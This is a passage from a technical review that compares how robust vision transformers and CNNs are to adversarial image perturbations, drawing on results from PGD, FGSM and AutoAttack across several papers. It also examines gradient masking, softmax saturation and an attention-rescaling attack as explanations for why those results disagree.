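| Swin-T | 78.8 | 33.5 | 6.0 | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| Swin-S | 81.8 | 40.0 | 12.4 | 3.2 | 0.2 |
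| Swin-B | 82.3 | 38.8 | 11.1 | 4.1 | 0.3 |
| ConvNeXt-S (CNN) | 82.7 | 42.4 | 8.1 | 2.6 | 0.0 |
| SEResNet50 (CNN) | 75.7 | 35.4 | 4.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| ResNet50-32x4d (CNN) | 77.6 | 28.2 | 3.2 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| ResNet18 (CNN) | 70.0 | 24.9 | 2.0 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

DeiT-S and the ResNet-50 are the fairest models to compare because they classify unmodified images equally well. At ε = 0.001, DeiT-S has 48.9% accuracy and the ResNet-50 has 28.2%, with a sampling error of only about four points on the difference. ViT-B/16 also has 48.9%. Swin-S has 40.0%, so it loses more than half its accuracy to a change small enough to disappear when pixel values are rounded for an ordinary image file. At ε = 0.01, no model in the table has more than 1.8% accuracy.

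The paper's text doesn't match this table. Shao and colleagues write that ViT-S/16 keeps 55.4% at the smallest budget while CNNs keep at most 30.0%. But two CNNs in the table exceed 30.0%. They are SEResNet50, a ResNet that reweights its channels, and ConvNeXt-S, a 2022 CNN that borrows heavily from transformer design. A separate experiment in the paper lists ConvNeXt-S at 15.9% under what should be the same attack. This is probably a copying error, because the model's AutoAttack result is also 15.9%. If the main table is right, ViT and DeiT-S have a clear lead over every CNN at this budget, but the difference between Swin-S and ConvNeXt-S is within sampling error.

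Larger models are not reliably harder to attack. DeiT-S does 12 points better than DeiT-T at ε = 0.001, but DeiT-B does no better than DeiT-S. Swin also stops improving after its small version, and even Swin-L, with 197 million parameters, keeps only 38.7%. Comparing a tiny model from one family with a base model from another can therefore mislead.

Testing at only one attack budget can mislead about whether distillation from a CNN teacher makes DeiT more robust. The distilled DeiT-B leads the undistilled one by nine points at ε = 0.001 but trails it slightly at 0.005. The tiny and small versions cross over in the same way, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

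The training method can matter as much as the architecture. Shao and colleagues also tested a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet alone with sharpness-aware minimisation, which searches for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. It kept 63.4% accuracy at ε = 0.001 and 20.1% at 0.005, compared with 48.9% and 6.0% for the ViT-B/16 in the table. The 14.5-point gap at ε = 0.001 between these two networks of the same design is wider than the gap between DeiT-S and Swin-S.

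All these figures are upper limits on robust accuracy. Shao and colleagues used the default step size of their attack library, Foolbox, but did not report it, so readers have to check the code to learn how far the attack can move an image. AutoAttack gives lower figures for the same models, with the largest drops for Swin.

### FGSM and PGD can rank models differently

Bhojanapalli and colleagues compared ViTs with ResNets under FGSM and PGD at one grey level, varying the amount of pre-training data. They trained some models only on ImageNet and pre-trained others on ImageNet-21k or JFT-300M, a Google dataset of 300 million images. The paper plots the results but doesn't give the numbers, so only the rankings can be compared.

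Among models trained on ImageNet alone, ViTs were more robust than ResNets of similar size, by a larger margin under PGD than under FGSM. With ImageNet-21k pre-training, ViTs were more robust than ResNets to PGD but less robust to FGSM. With JFT-300M pre-training, larger models were more robust to FGSM, but under PGD the benefit of size diminished above about 300 million parameters.

Bhojanapalli and colleagues suggest that the disagreement comes from ViT's patch-embedding layer. Each patch xᵢ enters the network only through the product eᵢ = xᵢE, so the gradient for its pixels is

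∂L/∂xᵢ = (∂L/∂eᵢ) Eᵀ

In a ViT, all 768 pixel values in a patch get their gradients from a single vector through a single matrix, so even one gradient computation gives a pattern coordinated across a 16×16 region. A ResNet starts with small overlapping filters, and its first gradient is less coordinated over long distances. FGSM may therefore get a better direction from a ViT than from a ResNet, and PGD would reduce this difference by recomputing the gradient at every step.

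This explanation is plausible but untested. Bhojanapalli and colleagues show that PGD's perturbations line up with patch boundaries on ViTs and look less organised on ResNets, which fits the first half of the argument. A direct test would be to change only the embedding layer and see whether the ranking under FGSM changes.

Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, provide a partial check because they ran both attacks at five budgets. They report the share of images a model misclassifies after the attack, and subtracting that from 100% gives robust accuracy. Their test images came from a 2017 competition and are easier than ImageNet's validation set. ResNet-50 classifies 93.0% of them correctly, compared with 76.1% on ImageNet. Each cell below gives robust accuracy under PGD-20, then under FGSM.

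| Model and training data | Clean | 0.1/255 | 0.3/255 | 0.5/255 | 1/255 | 3/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet-21k first | 90.7 | 77.4 / 80.9 | 36.4 / 61.3 | 13.5 / 47.2 | 2.5 / 33.7 | 0.1 / 20.3 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet only | 85.6 | 70.8 / 73.3 | 31.7 / 47.8 | 12.9 / 32.9 | 3.2 / 16.6 | 0.5 / 9.0 |
| ViT-L/16, ImageNet only | 79.2 | 55.1 / 63.2 | 23.0 / 48.6 | 9.4 / 40.2 | 2.9 / 29.7 | 0.8 / 21.2 |
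| ResNet-50, ImageNet only | 93.0 | 64.2 / 72.5 | 13.7 / 36.9 | 2.1 / 22.4 | 0.5 / 10.6 | 0.0 / 6.1 |
| ResNet-50, Instagram images first | 96.3 | 60.6 / 73.7 | 9.8 / 39.1 | 3.0 / 27.0 | 1.6 / 16.2 | 0.6 / 12.5 |

The pre-trained ViT-B/16 beats both ResNets under both attacks, so the reversal that Bhojanapalli and colleagues saw does not appear here. But that reversal occurred only with a ResNet pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, which Benz and colleagues did not test. Their results support the milder claim that FGSM narrows a ViT's lead. At 0.3/255, the ViT-B/16 trained only on ImageNet still classifies 2.3 times as many images correctly as the matching ResNet-50 under PGD, but 1.3 times as many under FGSM.

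The ViT-L/16 trained only on ImageNet is 14 points less accurate than ResNet-50 on clean images. It is also less accurate under both attacks at 0.1/255, but more accurate by 0.3/255. At the smallest perturbation budgets, robust accuracy mostly reflects clean accuracy.

In a separate test on ImageNet's validation images at 0.3/255, Benz and colleagues broke the results down by class. Accuracy for the pre-trained ViT-L/16 ranged from zero for "screen" to 100% for "yellow lady's slipper", an orchid. The ViTs did better than the CNNs in more than 945 of the 1,000 classes, so a few easy classes can't explain their lead. This variation in accuracy is another reason to draw test images at random across classes.

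*On the Robustness of Vision Transformers to Adversarial Examples*, by Kaleel Mahmood, Rigel Mahmood and Marten van Dijk, does include ResNets pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, under the name BiT-M. Under FGSM at ε = 0.062 (15.8/255) on ImageNet, the two BiT-M models kept 28.7% and 60.9% accuracy, while ViT-B/16 kept 23.1% and ViT-L/16 kept 27.9% at the same resolution. These results agree with Bhojanapalli and colleagues' finding for FGSM. Their finding for PGD cannot be checked at such a large budget, because every model's accuracy fell to 0.0%.

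The BiT-M model that kept 60.9% under FGSM was therefore no more robust than the others. At budgets this large, the FGSM ranking poorly predicts how models perform under stronger attacks.

### Where the ImageNet studies disagree

Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and Déforges (2021) state in the abstract of *Reveal of Vision Transformers Robustness against Adversarial Attacks* that ViTs, with or without added convolutional parts, are more robust than CNNs. Their results at 1/255 are mixed. Under ten-step PGD, ViT-S/16 was the most robust, but ResNet-50 did better than ViT-B/16 and about as well as ViT-L/16. Under FGSM, ResNet-50 did better than ViT-S/16 and ViT-B/16 but worse than ViT-L/16. At 4/255, PGD fooled every model on at least 98.4% of the images.

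Part of the disagreement with Shao and colleagues may come from the choice of images. Aldahdooh and colleagues used 1,000 images that all ten of their models classified correctly, so no model started with an advantage in clean accuracy. The attack also took ten steps of ε/10, just enough to reach the limit of ε, and may have ended before finding the strongest perturbation for some models.

Checkpoints with the same name also differ between studies. ViT-B/16 pre-trained on ImageNet-21k has a clean accuracy of 75.7% in Shao et al., 81.4% in Benz et al. and 81.8% in Aldahdooh et al. ResNet-50 has 76.1% in Benz et al. and 79.0% in Aldahdooh et al. Shao et al. use "ResNet50-32x4d" as their ResNet-50, but Aldahdooh et al. identify it as a ResNeXt-50, a variant that splits its convolutions into groups. ViT-S/16, however, has almost the same clean accuracy in both of these papers, 77.6% and 77.9%,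 and in both it beats ViT-B/16 under PGD.

A third comparison, in *Patch-Fool* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), supports Shao and colleagues' ranking. The paper proposes an attack that changes a single patch without limiting the pixel values, and DeiT does worse than ResNet under this attack. The paper also tests ordinary whole-image PGD with 20 steps, using the undistilled DeiT models.

| Model | Clean | 0.255/255 | 0.765/255 | 1.275/255 |
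|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-Ti | 72.0 | 41.5 | 6.7 | 1.5 |
| DeiT-S | 79.5 | 53.7 | 11.4 | 2.9 |
| DeiT-B | 81.9 | 52.2 | 10.1 | 2.3 |
| Swin-T | 81.0 | 38.8 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Swin-S | 82.4 | 47.2 | 6.8 | 0.4 |
| Swin-B | 84.5 | 47.2 | 7.3 | 1.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.2 | 35.0 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 42.1 | 2.6 | 0.2 |

DeiT is again more robust than Swin, and Swin is more robust than a ResNet that needs a similar amount of computation. Models larger than the small version of either transformer are again no more robust. The families still overlap, since ResNet-152 beats Swin-T at the smallest attack budget and matches DeiT-Ti.

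The two studies agree less closely on accuracy than on ranking. For DeiT-S, Fu and colleagues report 53.7% at 0.255/255 and 2.9% at 1.275/255, while Shao and colleagues report 48.9% and 7.1%. Fu and colleagues' attack is thus weaker at the small budget and stronger at the large one, which different step-size rules could explain. Figures from the two papers don't belong in the same ranking, even though both attacks are called PGD and use the same ε.

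Fu and colleagues also write that DeiT-Ti comes within a point of ResNet-152 with 46 times fewer parameters. However, their parameter counts for the ResNets appear to be file sizes in megabytes. They give ResNet-50 98 million parameters, while Shao and colleagues list 25 million for theirs, which would take up about 100 megabytes at four bytes each. If so, the ratio is closer to 12. This doesn't affect their comparison by amount of computation.

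Studies disagree more in their conclusions than in their measurements. Mahmood and colleagues conclude that vision transformers are no more secure than CNNs, while several other studies conclude that they are more robust. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, attribute this kind of conflict to the choice of perturbation budget, ε, because a study at a tiny ε can find a difference that has vanished at a large one. They recommend comparing whole curves of accuracy against ε. The tables above fit this explanation, since DeiT-S leads its ResNet counterpart by around 20 points at ε = 0.25/255, but the gap has disappeared by 4/255.

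### BEiT

The tables so far don't include BEiT. The best measurement of it with a stated protocol is in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Masked Autoencoders via Test-time Frequency-domain Prompting* (Huang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), which compares five ways of training the same ViT-B/16 architecture on ImageNet. The four self-supervised models were pre-trained without labels, then fine-tuned with labels for 100 epochs. The attack was PGD with 20 steps.

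| Training | Clean | 0.5/255 | 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 81.8 | 26.2 | 8.8 |
| BEiT (predicts visual tokens) | 83.2 | 25.0 | 6.9 |
| PeCo (predicts tokens from a different tokenizer) | 84.5 | 31.2 | 13.1 |
| MAE (predicts pixels) | 83.6 | 14.3 | 1.9 |
| MoCo v3 (matches views of the same image) | 83.1 | 32.1 | 11.9 |

BEiT is one or two points less accurate than the supervised model under PGD, but with the CW loss at 1/255 it is more accurate, at 21.6% compared with 18.6% for the supervised model. It would be fair to call them equally robust. MAE, which fills in missing pixels directly, is far easier to attack than BEiT at both budgets, although its clean accuracy is slightly higher. So masked pre-training by itself neither protects a ViT nor harms it, and two similar methods can differ by more than ten points.

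The supervised model is probably DeiT-B, whose published clean accuracy is also 81.8%. If it is, the results fit with those of Shao and colleagues remarkably well. Arranged by budget in grey levels, the figures from the two studies form one falling curve:

| ε | Robust accuracy | Study |
|---|---|---|
| 0.255/255 | 46.6% | Shao and colleagues |
| 0.5/255 | 26.2% | Huang and colleagues |
| 0.765/255 | 14.3% | Shao and colleagues |
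| 1/255 | 8.8% | Huang and colleagues |
| 1.275/255 | 6.0% | Shao and colleagues |

This agreement allows a rough comparison between BEiT and Swin. The geometric mean of two neighbouring results from Shao and colleagues estimates the accuracy midway between their attack budgets. For DeiT-B, it gives 25.8% near 0.5/255 and 9.3% near 1/255, close to what Huang and colleagues measured. For Swin-B, it gives about 21% and 7%. BEiT, at 25.0% and 6.9%, would be near DeiT-B at the smaller budget and level with Swin-B at the larger one. Because this comparison combines two protocols, a reliable ranking of BEiT and Swin would require running both models on the same images.

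Huang and colleagues did not run FGSM, and no study with a stated protocol appears to give an FGSM result for BEiT.

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure all four families under one protocol. Most recent figures come from papers that propose a change to the model or a way to detect attacks and use an undefended transformer as the baseline.

*Protego* (2025) tested ViT-B/16, ViT-B/32 and DeiT-Tiny on ImageNet under several attacks, including FGSM and PGD. DeiT-Tiny had the lowest accuracy under every attack. This is weak evidence about DeiT as a family, because DeiT-Tiny has about 6 million parameters and the ViT-B models have nearly 90 million. Shao and colleagues found that DeiT-Tiny was much less robust than DeiT-Small, which was as robust as ViT-B/16.

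The DeiT baselines in *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (2026) again show that the effect of model size depends on the attack. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the tiny model was the most robust to a targeted version of AutoAttack's adaptive PGD, keeping 17.5% accuracy, compared with 10.3% for the small model and 11.9% for the base model. Under a CW attack it was the least robust, keeping 55.1%, compared with 67.4% for small and 71.4% for base.

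*QUEST* (2026), which proposes a modified attention formula, reports much higher accuracy for ViT-L/16 models trained with DeiT's recipe and attacked at 1/255. The baseline, which normalises queries and keys, keeps 59.0% under FGSM and 51.8% under PGD, and the modified model keeps 62.9% and 53.5%. Neither model has had adversarial training. At the same nominal budget, Huang and colleagues' supervised ViT-B/16 kept 8.8% under PGD, and none of the ViTs in Benz and colleagues' study kept more than 4.2%.

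A different attention formula might account for some of this, but the baseline is nearly as high as the proposed model. One possible cause is that the attack budget was applied after normalisation. With ImageNet's usual standard deviations, a nominal 1/255 would then be only about 0.22/255 in pixels, and Shao and colleagues measured 46.6% for DeiT-B at a similar budget of 0.255/255. An attack with few or small steps could have a similar effect. Until someone checks the actual pixel change, the figures can be used only to compare the two models in that table.

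### CIFAR-10

The accuracy of undefended models also collapses on CIFAR-10 at the usual perturbation budget. Mahmood and colleagues attacked models at ε = 0.031 (7.9/255) and counted only images that a model had classified correctly before the attack.

| Model | Clean | FGSM | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 98.6 | 37.9 | 1.8 |
| ViT-B/16 | 98.9 | 39.5 | 0.0 |
| ViT-L/16 | 99.1 | 56.3 | 1.2 |
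| BiT-M-R50x1 | 97.5 | 66.0 | 0.0 |
| BiT-M-R101x3 | 98.7 | 85.2 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-56 | 92.8 | 23.0 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-164 | 93.8 | 29.0 | 0.0 |

Two ViTs keep 1.8% and 1.2% accuracy under PGD, but this is not a sign of robustness, because an adaptive version of PGD brought every model to 0.0%. According to the paper's *Supplemental Material*, the non-adaptive attack took 20 steps of 0.00155, which add up to exactly ε and leave no margin for a step in the wrong direction.

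FGSM's results are also unstable. The larger BiT-M model keeps 85.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the supplement lists the same architecture at 1.2% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The smaller BiT-M model drops only from 66.0% to 36.0%. Either the 1.2% is an error or a single-step attack can almost completely fail on one model and succeed on its close relative. An FGSM result alone wouldn't show which had happened.

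In *Empirical Evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe Methods for Constructing White-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Korotkova and Katrutsa (2025) fine-tuned a ViT to 97.28% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. At ε = 8/255, their table gives 22.58% accuracy under FGSM and 97.28% under ten-step PGD. The table is easy to misread because PGD seems to have had no effect, even at ε = 64/255.

The two rows use different limits. FGSM follows the usual ℓ∞ rule, but the PGD rows use an ℓ1 limit, under which the changes to all the values must add up to no more than 8/255:

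Σᵢ |δᵢ| ≤ 8/255

FGSM changed all 150,528 values of the enlarged image, so its changes could add up to 150,528 times PGD's ℓ1 limit. If PGD spread its permitted change evenly, each value would move by about 0.00005 of a grey level. The PGD figures therefore don't measure robustness under the ℓ∞ threat model, and only the FGSM row is comparable with other work.

Korotkova and Katrutsa conclude from the same table that their preferred attack, the Frank-Wolfe method, works best on ViT. That conclusion relies on the method's ten-step row, which gives 94.0%, 93.62%, 93.09% and 92.08% at the four budgets. The same four numbers and the same average number of changed values appear in their table for ResNet-56. With five steps the method left ViT at 97.21% or higher, so the ten-step row is probably a copying error.

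Even the FGSM rows don't compare the two networks fairly. At 8/255 the ViT keeps 22.58% accuracy and ResNet-56 keeps 50.72%, but the attacker could change 49 times as many input values on the ViT. Mahmood and colleagues instead found ViT-B/16 well ahead of ResNet-56 under FGSM at almost the same budget.

*Mechanistic Understandings of Representation Vulnerabilities and Engineering Robust Vision Transformers* (2025) reports that an undefended ViT-B/16 has 21% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under PGD-20 and 23% under PGD-100. Accuracy should not rise under a longer attack with the same settings, although a difference of two points may be noise. Both figures would be implausibly high at a perturbation limit of 8/255, where Mahmood and colleagues found at most 1.8% accuracy for any ViT.

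Measuring a difference between undefended models on CIFAR-10 requires smaller budgets and equal image sizes. Shao and colleagues come closest to these conditions. They fine-tuned a pre-trained ViT with 4×4 patches, because ViTs trained on CIFAR-10 alone hardly converge, and compared it with a WideResNet under ten-step PGD. At ε = 0.003, or 0.765/255, the ViT kept 62.4% accuracy and the WideResNet 59.2%. If they used all 10,000 test images, this 3.2-point gap would exceed the sampling error of about 1.4 points, but it would not if they used 1,000, as in their ImageNet tests. The WideResNet fell to 8.5% at 2.55/255 and to zero at 7.65/255. Accuracy thus falls more slowly than on ImageNet, where their ResNet-50 kept 3.2% at 0.765/255, so a useful set of budgets for undefended CIFAR-10 models runs from about 0.5/255 to 3/255.

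## Checking whether PGD has overestimated a model's robustness

Robust accuracy under PGD is only an upper limit on a model's true robust accuracy, because PGD can miss some of the model's failures. It misses a larger share on some models than on others, so some PGD rankings that include undefended transformers are wrong. When Shao and colleagues repeated their ImageNet test at ε = 0.001 with AutoAttack instead of 40-step PGD, Swin fell from well above the ResNet-50 to below it.

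| Model | PGD-40 | AutoAttack | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 55.4 | 48.1 | 7.3 |
| ViT-B | 48.9 | 39.8 | 9.1 |
| DeiT-S | 48.9 | 30.2 | 18.7 |
| DeiT-B | 46.6 | 20.4 | 26.2 |
| DeiT-B, distilled | 55.6 | 42.7 | 12.9 |
| Swin-S | 40.0 | 7.9 | 32.1 |
| Swin-B | 38.8 | 2.4 | 36.4 |
| ConvNeXt-S (CNN) | 42.4 | 15.9 | 26.5 |
| SEResNet50 (CNN) | 35.4 | 21.6 | 13.8 |
| ResNet50-32x4d (CNN) | 28.2 | 13.2 | 15.0 |

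Swin-B leads the ResNet-50 by 10.6 points under PGD but trails it by 10.8 under AutoAttack. ViT-B's lead over the ResNet-50 grows from 20.7 points under PGD to 26.6 under AutoAttack, so a weak attack can't be the reason ViT-B did better. DeiT-B still beats the ResNet-50 under AutoAttack but is now level with SEResNet50.

ViT-B and DeiT-B have the same architecture but are 2.3 points apart under PGD and 19.4 apart under AutoAttack, so at least part of PGD's overestimate for DeiT-B must come from how Touvron and colleagues trained it. ConvNeXt-S has no attention, yet its accuracy drops as much as DeiT-B's from PGD to AutoAttack, so attention isn't necessary for a large drop. This comparison uses ConvNeXt-S's PGD figure of 42.4% and assumes the conflicting 15.9% is a copying error. Such an error is more likely because MLP-Mixer has the same mismatch, and its lower figures also match its AutoAttack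 results.

At ε = 0.003, ViT-B has 5.4% accuracy under AutoAttack, while DeiT-B, Swin-B and the ResNet-50 have 0.3% or less. Comparing undefended models under AutoAttack therefore requires budgets below about half a grey level.

### What AutoAttack adds

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that evaluators have no settings to tune. It combines four attacks and counts the model as failing on an image if any of them succeeds.

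1. APGD with cross-entropy runs for 100 steps, starting with a step size of 2ε. Each move combines 75% of the new step with 25% of the previous move. After steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99, the attack checks its progress. It halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or if the best loss hasn't improved since then and the step size was already unchanged. After halving, it returns to the best point so far.
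2. APGD with a targeted DLR loss runs nine times, each time aiming at one of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the clean image.
3. FAB looks for the smallest change that moves the image across the boundary between the true class and a target class. It approximates that boundary as linear at each step and also tries nine targets.
4. Square Attack uses no gradients. It changes randomly placed squares of the image, keeps the changes that help, and stops after 5,000 queries.

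For a target class t, the loss in the second attack is

−(z_y − z_t) / (z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2)

where z₍ₖ₎ is the k-th highest score. Aiming at several classes helps because an untargeted attack tends to head for whichever wrong class currently has the highest score, even if the boundary with another class is closer. On an adversarially trained ImageNet network at 4/255, replacing the untargeted DLR loss with the targeted one lowered accuracy from 32.0% to 27.7%.

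AutoAttack's gradient attacks also run for much longer, taking up to 1,900 iterations per image, compared with 40 in Shao and colleagues' PGD test. A large drop in accuracy from PGD to AutoAttack therefore doesn't prove gradient masking, since a short or badly tuned PGD attack would produce one too. Separate results for AutoAttack's four attacks would help distinguish these causes, but Shao and colleagues report only the combined figure.

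Croce and Hein's results on CIFAR-10 show how to interpret the accuracy left by each attack. On Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network, the three gradient attacks left between 44.28% and 44.75% accuracy, and Square Attack left 53.10%. Normally, as here, the gradient attacks give similar results and the attack without gradients is weaker. On a 2019 defence by Atzmon and colleagues, APGD with cross-entropy left 79.67% and the targeted DLR version left 41.16%, so changing the loss removed most of the masking. On a 2020 defence by Xiao and colleagues, Square Attack left 20.44%, while the best gradient attack left 32.34%. An attack without gradients should not reduce accuracy by that much more than the gradient attacks unless the gradients are misleading.

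AutoAttack's result is still an upper limit on robust accuracy, and Croce and Hein recommend it as a minimum test. Even so, it gave a lower figure than the original papers reported for 48 of 49 deterministic defences, by more than ten points in 13 cases.

### What the loss curves can establish

Shao and colleagues argue that weak optimisation does not explain ViT's advantage. They plot the cross-entropy loss against the number of PGD steps for ViT-S/16 and ResNet18, at ε = 0.01 and 0.03. ViT's loss converges to a much lower value than ResNet18's, which they take to mean that the attack had enough steps and ViT is harder to fool.

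The conclusion holds up for ViT at ε = 0.001, but the curves are poor evidence for it. A flat curve shows only that more steps of the same attack won't help, and a model with masked gradients can produce one too. The height of the curve is also hard to compare between models. Once a wrong class has clearly overtaken the true one, the cross-entropy is

L = −z_y + log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) ≈ max_j zⱼ − z_y

so doubling all of a network's scores roughly doubles the loss without changing any prediction. ResNet18 might reach a higher loss partly because its scores are larger.

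The curves also cover only one transformer, ViT-S, on which PGD does fairly well. At ε = 0.001, switching from PGD to AutoAttack lowers ViT-S's accuracy by 7.3 points, compared with 36.4 for Swin-B. Even for ViT-S, the gap is larger at ε = 0.003, where accuracy falls from 24.6% under PGD to 6.0% under AutoAttack. The AutoAttack results are much better support for ViT's lead over CNNs, and they contradict the idea that PGD is reliable for vision transformers in general.

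### Gradients that bypass the attention weights

Changing an image can affect an attention layer in two ways. It can change the values that the layer averages, or it can change the weights of that average. If A is the matrix of attention weights and V the matrix of values, the product rule gives

d(AV) = (dA)V + A(dV)

*Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto et al., 2022) compares the sizes of these two terms in ViT and DeiT models on a natural image. In the first six layers, the median ratio of the attention term to the value term was between 0.027 and 0.066, which the paper summarises as a factor of about 20. PGD therefore follows nearly the same gradient as it would if the attention weights were constant, and it may miss perturbations that work by redirecting attention.

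The softmax explains why the attention term is so small. Suppose a token attends to two others, and the score of the first is higher by Δ. Their weights are

a₁ = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ))  and  a₂ = e^(−Δ) / (1 + e^(−Δ))

and the derivative of a₂ with respect to its own score is a₁a₂. When Δ = 2, the second token has a weight of 0.12 and the derivative is 0.10. When Δ = 10, both are about 0.000045. The softmax is then saturated: a small change to the scores has almost no effect on the weights, although a large enough change could reverse them.

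Lovisotto and colleagues tested their argument by adding a loss on the attention scores before the softmax, which pushes other tokens to attend to a patch that the attacker controls. On 1,000 ImageNet images, with a 16×16-pixel patch in the top left corner, 250-step PGD with cross-entropy reduced ViT-B's accuracy to 13.5%. Adding the version of the loss aimed at the class token's attention reduced it to 2.6%. For DeiT-B, the same addition lowered accuracy only from 36.0% to 33.7%, while adding momentum to ordinary PGD lowered it to 16.8%.

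These results show that PGD with cross-entropy can miss attacks on attention, but they come from a different threat model, in which the attacker could set the pixels of one patch to any value but could not change the rest of the image. Under a small ℓ∞ budget, the attacker can change every patch only slightly and may be unable to move the attention scores far enough to redirect attention. In that case, a small gradient through the attention weights would accurately reflect what the attacker can do.

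The argument also doesn't explain the pattern in the AutoAttack results. The measured ratios are similar for ViT and DeiT, but DeiT loses far more accuracy when AutoAttack replaces PGD. The two studies may have used different checkpoints, and Lovisotto and colleagues did not measure Swin, so the comparison is rough.

### Can underflow in attention mislead PGD?

Jain and Dutta (2024), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers*, propose a numerical cause. A computer can't represent arbitrarily small positive numbers, so a small enough exponential underflows, meaning it becomes exactly zero. Yu and Xu (2023), in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*, give the approximate gaps at which this happens: 16.64 in half precision, 103.28 in single precision and 744.44 in double precision.

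Extending the two-token example gives the following values.

| Gap Δ | Weight of second token | Half precision | Single precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.12 | Nonzero | Nonzero |
| 10 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | Nonzero | Nonzero |
| 20 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | Zero | Nonzero |
| 120 | 7.7 × 10⁻⁵³ | Zero | Zero |

Yu and Xu studied underflow in the final softmax, which turns class scores into probabilities. A vision transformer also has a softmax in every attention block, and Jain and Dutta conjecture that this makes it inherently prone to gradient masking. They measured the gap between the two highest attention scores in a normally trained ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-100. The gap reached roughly 40 in the first block, 200 in the sixth and 1,000 in the twelfth. Underflow in single precision is therefore possible in the later blocks but not in the first.

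It is less clear whether underflow matters in an attention block, because its effects there differ from those in the final softmax. In the final softmax, underflow can set the whole gradient to zero and stop PGD, which would still take a full step if the gradient were merely tiny. In an attention block, it removes only the term that passes through the attention weights, and the value term and residual connection still carry a gradient. With a gap of 120, exact arithmetic would restore a contribution of about 10⁻⁵², which would almost never change the sign of the total. Saturation is a more plausible problem than underflow, and more precise arithmetic would not fix it.

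A run in double precision would test this directly, since it raises the underflow threshold from about 103 to 744 without changing the model. Yu and Xu ran this kind of test on the final softmax. On a CNN defence with score gaps below 10, switching between half, single and double precision barely changed PGD's result. They conclude that floating-point errors, including both rounding and underflow, are a major cause of overestimated robustness but not the only one.

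### The Adaptive Attention Scaling attack

Jain and Dutta's remedy is to shrink the attention scores before running the attack. They add a factor λ to the attention formula:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(λQKᵀ / √d) V

A λ below 1 shrinks the gaps between scores, so the softmax saturates less. Adaptive Attention Scaling (AAS) chooses a separate factor for each attention block.

1. Take a trained model and a batch of clean training images, and draw a random offset for each block's factor.
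2. Measure how far the internal features of the rescaled model are from those of the original on these images. The measure is the sum, over all blocks, of the normalised distances between the two sets of features.
3. Adjust the offsets by gradient ascent to increase this distance, keeping every factor between 10⁻⁷ and 1. Do this for ten steps.
4. Keep the new factors and continue with the next batch.
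5. Fix the factors and run PGD or another attack on the rescaled model.

For their main test, Jain and Dutta adversarially trained a ViT-B/16 on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255. They compared it with two rescaled versions, one of which used the same hand-picked factor in every block.

| Attack | Original model | AAS | Points lost with AAS | One shared factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (clean accuracy) | 87.43 | 87.31 | 0.12 | 87.01 |
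| FGSM | 66.48 | 61.04 | 5.44 | 63.78 |
| PGD-20 | 63.14 | 58.21 | 4.93 | 60.64 |
| PGD-100 | 61.10 | 58.01 | 3.09 | 59.43 |
| CW loss | 59.98 | 57.73 | 2.25 | 58.13 |
| GAMA | 59.78 | 57.61 | 2.17 | 58.16 |

GAMA is a margin attack that also pushes the class scores away from their clean-image values in its early steps. AAS lowered accuracy under each attack, including by 3.09 points under PGD-100. Running ordinary PGD for 1,000 steps did not close this gap, and switching to the CW loss without rescaling closed about a third of it.

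According to Jain and Dutta's *Supplementary*, the drop grew from 2.37 points at a perturbation budget of 4/255 to 7.55 at 16/255. It also grew with the number of rescaled blocks. On an adversarially trained Swin-T, however, AAS lowered accuracy under PGD-100 by only 1.65 points, from 50.13% to 48.48%. That gives little reason to think underflow explains why undefended Swin models lose so much accuracy under AutoAttack.

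The most serious objection is that these figures describe the rescaled model rather than the original. Rescaling a network's attention scores produces a different classifier, unlike dividing its final class scores by a constant, which leaves every prediction unchanged. Jain and Dutta fix the new scaling factors and then attack the rescaled model, and the change in clean accuracy confirms that its predictions differ from the original's. The 58.01% is therefore the rescaled model's robust accuracy under PGD-100, not an upper limit for the original, which might classify some of those attacked images correctly. The small change in clean accuracy is only partly reassuring, because AAS is designed to make the two models' features as different as possible.

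An evaluator can avoid this problem by using the rescaled model only to create adversarial images and classifying them with the original model. Every image that the original misclassifies is a real failure, regardless of why rescaling helped.

Jain and Dutta's trials with a single shared factor are also hard to reconcile with the underflow explanation. A factor of 10⁻⁴ shrinks a gap of 1,000 to 0.1, so the second token gets about 90% as much weight as the first. Attention in every block should then be close to a plain average. Yet clean accuracy fell only from 87.43% to 86.23%. If the original attention had concentrated almost entirely on single tokens, accuracy should have fallen much further. The adversarially trained model probably already had fairly even attention, leaving little underflow to repair. The large gaps that Jain and Dutta plotted came from a different model, given standard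 training on another dataset.

The trial in the opposite direction, which multiplied the scores by ten, is better evidence that the scale of the scores affects PGD. It lowered clean accuracy to 85.71% but raised accuracy under PGD-100 by 5.7 points, to 66.78%. This apparent gain in robustness is likely due to gradient masking.

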